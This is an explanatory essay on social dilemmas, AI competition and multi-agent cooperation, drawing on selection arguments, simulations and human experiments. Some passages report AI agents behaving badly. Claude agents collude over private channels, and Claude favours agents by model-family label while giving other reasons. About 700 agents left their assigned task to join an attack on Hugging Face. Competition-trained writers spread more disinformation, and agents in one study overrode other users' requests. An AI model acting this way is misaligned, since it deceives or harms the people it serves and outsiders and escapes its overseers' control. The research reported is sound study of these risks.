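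*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection, which needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some leave more copies than others. AI systems meet all three because they have different goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy whatever performs best.

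Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the looser rule has all the options of the stricter one and a few more, so it should perform at least as well and sometimes better. Such small differences add up. If one agent in ten breaks the law when it can get away with it, and companies copy such agents 10% more often than the others in each round, the lawbreaking agents make up 93% of all agents after 50 rounds.

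Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI system at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. The AI may only be carrying out its assigned task, but people lose some control over what comes next.

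Hendrycks's best evidence is the history of AI research. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned for themselves, performed far better and were much harder to understand. Developers accepted systems they understood less because they wanted the performance. This shows that developers will give up a safety property under competition, but it doesn't show that the systems themselves become more willing to deceive or break laws.

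People also evolved under natural selection, yet they cooperate, largely because they can repay favours and earn good reputations. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms will protect people from AI. A far more capable system would gain little from human favours, so AI systems might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Van Lange and Bergmann found that cooperation is weaker between groups than between individuals, which makes this worry more plausible, although they studied only people.

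The argument depends on whether scruples are a disadvantage. In the example above, if companies copied the lawbreaking agents 10% less often instead of 10% more, the agents' share would fall from one in ten to less than one in a thousand after 50 rounds. Hendrycks's own account of web browsers includes a similar case. Microsoft used its dominant position to push Internet Explorer on people, but the browser became known as slow, unstable and insecure, and they stopped using it.

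However, Internet Explorer's faults annoyed its own users, whereas an agent that cheats a supplier or pollutes a river for its owner gives the owner no reason to switch. Competition therefore rewards companies for being trustworthy towards their customers, but gives them much less reason to treat anyone else well. Even customers can reward only what they notice, and Hendrycks points out that an AI that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is.

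In *Perfect Competition*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that real competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything people value and plenty of it is still here. In the lake example too, a farmer who keeps his filter on still makes money until 700 others have switched theirs off, so he can keep running it for a long time. *Studies On Slack* (2020), a later essay by Alexander, argues that the best results come from somewhere between total competition and none.

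*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, proposes that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. That depends on how much being nice costs. Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter, and the other farmers lose $999 in total. He would keep it on if he valued their money at about 30% of his own. At 5%, their loss would count as only about $50 to him, so he would still switch it off. If the filter cost $40, 5% would be enough for him to keep it on.

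A fine of $300 a month would work at any level of selfishness, and the farmers would have good reason to vote for it, since it would take each from nothing to $700. Krier hopes that AI agents could negotiate such arrangements even without a government. Hendrycks also accepts that people could change the direction of selection. He recommends better training goals, internal constraints that work like a conscience, and regulation, though he says each has flaws. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest where no authority covers all the competitors, as with rival countries.

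### Power

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people with power choose what technology is for. They say higher productivity raises wages only if employers want more workers and those workers can bargain for a share of the gains, contrary to the common belief that wages eventually rise regardless.

Suppose 100 people in a workshop make 100 chairs a day, and a new machine lets ten people make the same number. Output per worker is ten times higher, but the owner has no reason to hire anyone or to pay more. A different machine might let all 100 people make new and better furniture, and the owner would then want more workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think engineers could often build either machine. Which one they build depends on what investors and managers want, and on whether workers or voters can object.

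The argument that power steers technology is more specific than amplification because it depends on whose intentions count. It is also less gloomy than it sounds, because if it is right, unions, competition policy and elections can steer technology too. It would be hard to defend if AI raised wages as much where workers had no bargaining power as where they had a lot.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people will lose the power they would need to make societies more cooperative. They say governments and markets serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. States need taxpayers, officials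 and soldiers, so even a dictator must keep enough people willing to work for him.

If AI does most of the work, this dependence fades. Wages shrink, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Taxes come from AI profits, so the government has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those funded by oil, which need little from their citizens and often give them little say.

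AI can strengthen competition and self-interest even if no system is hostile and each does exactly what its owner asks. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose to faster rivals, and countries face the same pressure from other countries. These changes also reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against limits on it, which makes them richer.

Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, in which governments tax AI and give everyone an income, would leave people dependent for their living on a state that no longer needed them. They might live comfortably for as long as the state remained generous. Collective wellbeing could rise for years while people became less able to protect it, and income statistics would not show the danger.

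The comparison with oil states offers some evidence, but it doesn't settle how strong the effect would be, because there is no known example of a state that needed none of its people. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and stayed one, but it still needs its people to work and pay taxes. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. This suggests that voting gives people some protection even when the economy doesn't need them, though pensioners live alongside workers and soldiers whom the state does need.

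*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People who are losing jobs and influence may well fight back while they can still vote and strike, as the Hollywood writers did. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including laws that require human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they warn that the more money a restriction costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and that a country that restricts AI while others don't may fall behind. They believe that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

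### How AI companies treat each other

The companies that develop AI are in a social dilemma of their own. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The sum covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. The Next Web adds that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses generate.

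Companies in a race would spend like this, but so would companies that expected many customers. The figure is also weak evidence about safety, which the teams in the race model sacrifice, because a company can buy many chips and still test its models carefully. The commitments probably make it harder to slow down later, since a company that owes decades of rent on its data centres loses more from each month it holds back a product.

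Some of the leaders nevertheless say they want limits. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather give up on superintelligence than let humans lose control.

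An agreement like this needs a measure of ability that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it.

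Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. The fish farmers would have a similar problem if their pact covered only one kind of waste, since each would have a reason to release more of the other kinds. The objection is serious, though it also suits a company that might not want to be bound by a rival's metric.

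The exchange is still some evidence against the bleakest view of racing. Kaplan gave a direct competitor information that he could have kept private. In the race model, two teams with moderate enmity face a 42% risk when each knows the other's capability, compared with 56% when each knows only its own. Shared figures would also help the companies check whether the others were keeping a promise. But proposing a limit is easy, and the exchange doesn't show whether a company would keep to one that delayed a product it wanted to sell.

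An agreement between competitors to hold back a product also looks a lot like a cartel. Limits that only the richest companies could afford to meet might protect those companies from smaller rivals as well as protect the public. This is one reason to want governments involved.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

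Sharing alerts is useful and fairly cheap, since a company that learns of a rival's accident can avoid repeating it. Delaying a release is expensive, and without common limits each company decides for itself whether to delay. Most people in public goods games contribute if they expect others to, and companies may behave similarly. A company that signed an agreement has less reason to expect restraint from rivals that did not sign.

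## Simulated societies of AI agents

The race model and the factory example are calculations of what rational players would do. Researchers can also simulate a social dilemma thousands of times on a computer, with players that evolve or learn from experience. If a rule raises cooperation in such a simulation, the mechanism behind it is possible. The result doesn't establish that people would respond the same way, because a programmer chose how the simulated people behave.

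Researchers can learn a good deal about language models by having them play games with each other, but little about people. The results still matter to people because companies already use these models as agents that deal with each other on people's behalf.

### Agents that copy a player

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates groups in which AI agents replace some players. It compares three policies: the agents always contribute, each player controls the agents around her, or the agents copy the player.

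Agents that always contribute make a player richer without changing her incentive to keep her own tokens. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, she ends up with 6 more tokens by keeping her 10 than by contributing them, whether or not the agents contribute. If she controls the agents, she still keeps her own tokens and sets the agents to contribute theirs, since she gives up nothing when they do.

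Copying works because her choice now determines several contributions. Suppose two of the other three members are agents that copy her, and the last member contributes nothing. If she keeps her 10 tokens, the agents keep theirs, and she ends with those 10. If she contributes them, the agents contribute theirs too, and the pot of 30 grows to 48. Her quarter is 12 tokens, 2 more than if she had kept hers.

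| Copying agents among the other three | Result if she contributes 10 | Result if she keeps 10 | Multiplier at which contributing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 1 |

In general, suppose the player has *k* partners and a share *ρ* of them copy her. Each token she contributes brings in *ρk* more. The experimenter multiplies all of these by *r* and divides them among *k* + 1 members, so contributing pays when

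*r*(1 + *ρk*)/(*k* + 1) ≥ 1, which gives *r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(1 + *ρk*)

With three partners, two of whom copy, the threshold is 4/3, as in the table. Hintze and Adami derive the same condition. In their simulated groups of five, the threshold falls from 5 without agents to about 1.67 when half the partners copy.

A simulation tested the equation's predictions on a population of 1,024 players, each defined only by its probability of contributing. Players that earned more had more offspring, and a few offspring mutated at random. When agents copied, contributing had spread after 10,000 generations at the multipliers the equation predicts. The other two policies did not change the threshold.

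No humans took part, although a Michigan State University press release, *Study asks*, refers to "human players" who "gamed the system". Another version, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, adds that the agents "override natural human greed". The release also claims that letting players control the agents made matters worse, but in the paper, that policy left the players' own threshold unchanged and the agents contributed more.

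The equation assumes conditions more favourable to cooperation than most real groups would offer. In each simulated game only one player's earnings count, and every agent copies that player. If a group instead had two people and two agents, and the agents contributed the average of what the two people gave, one extra token from either person would bring half a token from each agent. The pool would grow by two tokens, and the person would get back 0.4 of that, or 0.8 tokens, and so still lose by contributing. Under this rule the break-even multiplier equals the number of people in the group, so at 1.6 the dilemma disappears only if one person plays with three agents.

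The agents' owners also have to leave the copying rule in place. If three copying agents and the player all contribute, everyone ends with 16 tokens. An owner who secretly resets an agent to keep its tokens gets 22, and the player still has a reason to contribute because the other two agents continue to copy the player. Somebody would have to stop owners from doing this, and Hintze and Adami do present copying as a rule governments could impose. They also assume that agents observe the player perfectly, which would be hard in practice.

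### Learning agents and planners

Reinforcement learning lets each simulated player change its behaviour during its lifetime, instead of leaving the choice of strategies to evolution. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017), an early example, used two simple video games. In one, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily put the other out of action. They rarely fired when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. In the other, two wolves hunted prey, and both earned more if they were close together when the prey was caught.

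Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks, which can carry out more complicated strategies, made agents more aggressive in the apple game but more cooperative in the hunt. Greater ability therefore made the agents better at whatever behaviour the game rewarded, rather than more cooperative or more aggressive in general.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planner that can change the rewards in games between two learning players. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so without the planner the players learn to defect. A bonus of more than 1 for cooperating, or a fine of more than 1 for defecting, would make cooperating the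 better choice.

The planner had to discover this on its own, which was difficult because a bonus doesn't immediately raise what the players earn from the game and only affects what they learn to do next. Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner estimate how each bonus would change the players' next learning step, and how that change would affect their combined earnings. With the planner active, the players learned to cooperate with high probability.

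At first the planner paid players to cooperate. Once cooperation was common, it fined defectors instead. Each method cost little because the behaviour it targeted was rare at the time. The sums the planner handed out fell towards zero.

When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off, cooperation survived in some games but not in others. It should survive in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. In a prisoner's dilemma, players can again gain by defecting once the planner is off. The players had learned which action earned the most reward, and nothing in the setup gave them any concern for each other that might have outlasted the bonuses.

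*The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), at the software company Salesforce, used a simulated society to design taxes. Workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. A planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and shared out the revenue, while the workers learned how to respond. The planner's score, equality multiplied by productivity, was 16% higher than the score under a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

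Some simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. This is a strength of the method, because a planner trained with such workers can take avoidance into account when it sets taxes. But the workers could avoid tax only in ways the simulation permitted, while real taxpayers can hire accountants to find others. The designers also chose how much weight the planner's score gave to equality. Less weight would have led to different taxes, so the simulation can't determine how much equality a society should want.

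Many resources are local, as when a farmer shares a well with some neighbours and a pasture with others. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Qin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 people in networks where each person has about four neighbours and shares a pool with them. Cooperators contribute to the pools around them, the pools grow by up to half, and a planner divides the result. Anyone whose own resources run too low can no longer contribute. People sometimes copy a neighbour, most often one who is doing better.

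Dividing each pool equally ended cooperation, because free riders received as much as contributors, and nearly everyone ended up with nothing. When the pool was divided in proportion to contributions, about half of the population kept cooperating, but people who stopped contributing received nothing and became too poor to start again. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), reached about 0.65.

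A planner trained to maximise average resources did much better. In networks where a few people have many connections, nearly everyone cooperated and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. That is roughly the lowest such a network allows when pools are divided equally, since well-connected people belong to more pools.

When trained from scratch, the planner failed in all eight attempts, and cooperation averaged 5%. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts after Qin and colleagues had it imitate three hand-written rules, one of which came from research on planners for human groups. On unfamiliar networks and over much longer periods, its results deteriorated in two of the four network types, and inequality rose sharply.

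Qin and colleagues then condensed the planner's decisions into a simpler rule. It mostly rewards contributions, but shares more equally where people are poor or where one person has many connections, and lets people with few connections keep more of their own pool. This rule held up better than the planner on all four types of network. That is encouraging for democratic use of AI planners, because people can read, dispute and vote on a written rule far more easily than a neural network. It is still unknown whether real people would behave like the simulated population.

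### Language models sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a common pool resource, a stock that anyone can draw on and that runs out if people take too much or put back too little. In one version, the agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone caught and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently.

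If five agents each catch 10 tons a month, they leave 50 tons, which grow back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If each catches 12 tons instead, they leave 40, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month they take everything. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, compared with 120 over a year at 10 tons a month.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested did worse than that. They ran each model 15 times, five times in each of three scenarios about fishing, grazing sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4-turbo in six. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never kept it going that long, and several used it up in the first month of every run.

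Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches, so greed doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and most of the talk was negotiation. Models that were better at judging what other agents believed also made their resource last longer.

Agents in Piatti and colleagues' simulation managed a shared resource much better when prompted to ask what would happen if everybody did the same, a form of moral reasoning called universalization. But according to the wording in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt also gave agents the sustainable catch, by stating that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than that amount. Some or all of the improvement may have come from agents not having to calculate this amount themselves, rather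 than from the moral principle.

A selfish newcomer could disrupt even a group that had learned restraint. Piatti and colleagues ran four GPT-4o agents together for three simulated months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The resource lasted the year in five of 15 runs, compared with eight without the newcomer. Catches also became more unequal, with the Gini coefficient rising from about 0.06 to 0.28. In one of the better runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

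All the agents in GovSim have equal rights, which makes agreement easier. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a version in which one agent is allowed to seize everything left in the pool, which is closer to the problem of a ruler no court can restrain.

The models tested in GovSim are now more than two years old, and newer ones are far better at the arithmetic. But CoopEval, a later set of tests, found that current leading models defect by default in social dilemmas unless the rules include something like a binding contract. This supports the case for contracts and verification tools. It also suggests that the reason models fail to cooperate has changed. The older models overfished because they couldn't predict the result, but newer ones may defect because they can work out that free riding benefits them.

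### Models that reason

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* by Li and Shirado (2025) found that this reasoning made them less cooperative. In a public goods game that doubled the pot, a model could contribute 100 points or keep them. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials and its reasoning model o1 in 20%. Reasoning models were also less likely to punish free riders, and in repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

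Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs as Machini Moralis* that GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its own payoff. This seems to count against the hope that smarter AI will be more cooperative. But GPT-4o's generosity may not have been much of a virtue, since a model that contributes regardless of the stakes may not have understood the game.

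de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested that possibility with a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. There is no dilemma, so a player who understands the rules always cooperates. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so only about 60% of the time. The reasoning models GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 did so every time.

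De Melo and colleagues also had each model play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Overall, the newer models were no less cooperative than the older ones. On average, they cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, while the older models ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner that always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, but in only 18% with one scripted to exploit them.

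These results fit with Li and Shirado's if reasoning makes models more responsive to incentives. A player earns more points by keeping them in a single round, but usually earns more by cooperating over 20 rounds with a partner who returns favours. Many people who cooperate also do so on the condition that their partner reciprocates. The models differed in the last round, when a player can defect without facing consequences later. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation and otherwise took account of the partner's facial expression.

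The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since newer models also differ in size and training. De Melo and colleagues found that newer models still did better in the harmony game when they had less time to think. The models played with scripted partners that never adapted, so the experiment doesn't show how two reasoning models would treat each other.

Developers' choices seem to matter at least as much as their models' ability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models competed and coordinated similarly but differed widely in how much they cooperated. Someone who knows which model her counterpart uses could exploit these differences, for example by defecting one round before GPT-5.2 would.

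### When everyone has an agent

Personal agents can make bargaining easier only if they work well together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four everyday situations, including a shared computing budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone.

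Some agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Simple rules helped. Agents did better with the shared budget when they had a designated leader and clear priorities, and more food orders succeeded when agents had to read their messages before ordering. These failures look more like poor teamwork than self-interest, and developers may well fix them. But they count against the assumption that negotiation between thousands of agents will take almost no time or effort.

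A single agent for everyone would avoid much of this if everyone trusted it. But users with conflicting interests might reasonably want their own agents, as they want their own lawyers.

Agents that cooperate well can also cooperate against others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and failures of coordination among groups of Claude agents. The agents colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel. Simulated agents may collude more readily than agents in real markets, although some pricing software already keeps prices high.

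### Regard for others

The planners and contracts described so far try to make cooperation serve each agent's own interest. Huang (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argues that realistic rules always leave some welfare unrealised, and that agents that give weight to others' welfare can close the gap. He also found benefits from such agents in experiments with language models on social dilemmas and resource-sharing tasks. He concludes that developers should build concern for others into AI as well as design good rules.

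In the four-player public goods game, contributing a token costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. An agent that values others' tokens more than half as much as its own will therefore contribute, even without a fine or contract. But if only one client has such an agent, that client ends with 4 tokens, so buyers may still prefer a selfish agent.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) investigated whether existing models show regard for one another. They put five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven realistic work situations. In one, an agent had just enough computing capacity to meet a deadline, but a newly arrived agent couldn't start unless the first gave up some of its jobs. In another, an agent managed a subordinate agent that was receiving abusive comments on its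 code. Cassel and colleagues recorded how often the agents shared, helped or offered comfort.

Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of cases on average, and the other models in 27% to 32%. The ranking changed with the situation. Grok was the most willing to give up its own jobs but never comforted a struggling peer, and Claude and GPT rarely did. Gemini was the most likely to offer that peer practical help.

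Some of the pattern resembles genuine concern. Claude helped more when another agent expressed more distress and less when helping required a greater sacrifice. When it designed experiments on other models, it protected larger ones more than smaller ones, which would make sense if larger models were more likely to have welfare.

In a resource-sharing test, however, Claude responded to the other agent's label rather than its actual behaviour. It gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when GPT-5.5 was labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but to the real Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when it was labelled as GPT-5.5. Claude usually explained its generosity as efficiency and its selfishness as a focus on its own task, without mentioning the label. Gemini also favoured its own family, but Grok treated other Groks worse than it treated other models.

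People tend to favour their own group, and the same bias in AI agents could have commercial effects. If a lender's agent were more generous to agents from its own model family, customers would get better or worse loans depending on which company's agent they used.

Cassel and colleagues measured behaviour and don't claim to have found a motive. An agent that comforts another may be imitating polite office emails, or carrying over its training to be helpful. It is also unclear whether models have any welfare to protect. Regard between AI systems is different from regard for people, and could harm people, because some safety methods rely on one model to report another's misbehaviour.

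According to Cassel and colleagues, about 700 AI agents went outside their assigned task to join a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by the AI evaluator METR attributed their participation to "a general inclination to help their peers", and some risked their own scores to do it. Their cooperation left outsiders worse off, though it remains disputed whether the agents cared about one another, treated the whole group as a single self or were repeating habits from training.

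### Training for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou of Stanford University tested whether competition rewards AI systems for acting less ethically. Two fairly small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played many different audience members and chose between competing texts. El and Zou then trained the two writing models on the winning texts.

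The writers became more persuasive and less honest. All the figures below are increases relative to the models before this training.

| What the model competed for | Gain in success | Increase in bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, 22.3%; populist rhetoric, 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, 16.3% |

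The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the training rewarded only approval, and some false claims evidently won more of it. This is a good demonstration of the selection that Hendrycks describes. In his example of companies that copy lawbreaking agents, Hendrycks assumes that dishonesty brings an advantage, whereas El and Zou let a simulated audience determine whether it did.

The size of the effect in real markets is much less certain. A relative increase of 188.6% could mean a rise from only 1 false post in 100 to about 3. The audience was a language model, which may be easier or harder to mislead than people, and it received no feedback that could reveal a false post. A real buyer who receives a faulty kettle can return it, warn others and avoid the seller next time, and a regulator can fine the company.

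Such penalties work best for claims that buyers can check. They are weaker for a campaign promise or a post about a distant event, because a reader may never learn that it was false and loses little personally by believing it. A developer could also change the training, for example by having a fact-checker reject false texts before the audience sees them. Honest writers would then be at less of a disadvantage, but a company that paid for the checks would still compete for attention with companies that didn't.

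## Experiments in which AI sets the rules for human groups

A language model played the buyers and voters in El and Zou's experiment, and programs played the workers and fishers in the other simulations. In three studies, researchers at Google DeepMind tested AI planners on people who were playing for money. They trained the planners with reinforcement learning, and the planners' rules won votes, raised cooperation or made a shared resource last longer. These studies are the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can help people cooperate, though the games were online and took about half an hour.

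### Training a planner for people

Economists usually design rules with equations. One success is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who thinks a painting is worth £100 does best to bid £100, because her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays.

Such proofs soon become very hard. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep mechanism design* that economists have only partly solved the case of two bidders and two items. The proofs also tend to assume that people calculate perfectly. A neural network can instead search for good rules by trial and error, an approach that Tacchetti and colleagues call "deep mechanism design".

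This search takes a great many games. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained their planner on about 10 million games of ten rounds each. A single group of volunteers would have needed more than a century of continuous play. The researchers therefore worked in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game under many different rules.
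2. They trained neural networks to predict what a person would do next, given what everyone had done so far. These networks served as virtual players.
3. They trained the planner on the virtual players.
4. They tested the planner on new people and compared it with other rules. The new recordings could then improve the virtual players, and the cycle could start again.

The second step is the weak point because virtual players imitate how people behaved under the old rules, but the planner may invent a rule that nobody has played under. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, since researchers need to know how people respond to good rules before they have found any. Repeating the cycle of recording and retraining helps. In one project they describe, researchers started with a random rule and, after about seven rounds, had one that was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

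### A rule that wins votes

Koster and colleagues tested whether a planner could find a way of sharing money that people would vote for. They used the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, but gave some players more money than others. One player received 10 coins each round, and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A "referee" then decided how to divide the pot.

Each group played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under each of two referees. The players then voted on which referee to keep for four more paid rounds. A referee chosen by three of the four players had a 75% chance of running those rounds, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

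The main alternatives to the planner were three rules from political philosophy. The egalitarian rule divides the pot equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule gives each player a share of the pot in proportion to the fraction of her coins she contributed, so a poor player who gives everything gets twice as much as a rich one who gives half.

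Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, two poor players contribute all 4 of theirs, and a third poor player contributes nothing. The pot of 13 grows to 20.8, and the players end the round with these amounts:

| Player | Egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player, contributes 5 of 10 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Each poor player who contributes 4 of 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
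| Poor player who contributes 0 of 4 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. The egalitarian rule rewards the free rider, and contributions fell when people played under it. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, which removes the social dilemma, but the rich player stays far ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example would have done better to keep all 10 coins. In the experiments, poor players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but rich players' contributions stayed flat.

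The planner arrived at a version of the liberal egalitarian rule with a penalty added. It paid players according to the fraction they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. People preferred it to every rival overall:

| Rival | Votes for the AI planner's rule |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A second AI planner, trained on purely selfish virtual players | 57.2% |
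| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The planner's margin over the liberal egalitarian rule was small. In the most unequal games, where the poor players had only 2 or 4 coins each, the planner received 47.4% of the votes and the rule received the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second AI planner learned to pay mostly the poor players, who had three of the four votes. Rich players soon stopped contributing, and the poor players lost out too. This is good evidence that the recordings of real people were useful. It also counts against relying on planners such as the AI Economist, whose simulated workers maximised only their own reward.

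To compare the AI with human referees, Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players, trained them for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. These referees were more reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poor players too little for generous contributions. The voters didn't know whether a referee was a human or an AI. Koster and colleagues accept that some might have preferred the human if they had known.

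Winning votes is different from making people care about each other. In a preprint of *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues report that the best predictor of a player's vote was how much the referee had paid her relative to the coins she started with. Statistical models that also included inequality or the other players' payouts fitted the votes less well. The planner seems to have succeeded mainly by making cooperation profitable for most of the group.

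### A planner that recommends connections

A planner can also change who interacts with whom, without changing the payments. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, linked people in networks of 16. In each of 15 rounds, a player cooperated with all her neighbours or none. Cooperating cost her 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. A player with five neighbours therefore paid 0.25 to give them 0.50 in total, so she was 0.25 better off defecting, whatever they did.

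Each round, the planner used the network and everyone's last choice to suggest links to make or break, which players could accept or refuse. McKee and colleagues compared the planner with a fixed network, with random suggestions, and with a clustering rule from earlier research that separates defectors from cooperators and links cooperators to each other. On average, about 70% of people cooperated at the start.

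| Who suggested links | Groups of 16 | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random suggestions | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering rule | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose during the game under only one of the four, the trained planner. It recommended a link between two cooperators nearly every time it could, and recommended breaking nearly every link between two defectors. Early in the game it also suggested many new links between defectors and cooperators, but later it became more protective of cooperators. By round 10, a typical cooperator had many neighbours of both kinds, while a typical defector had only a few, almost all of them cooperators.

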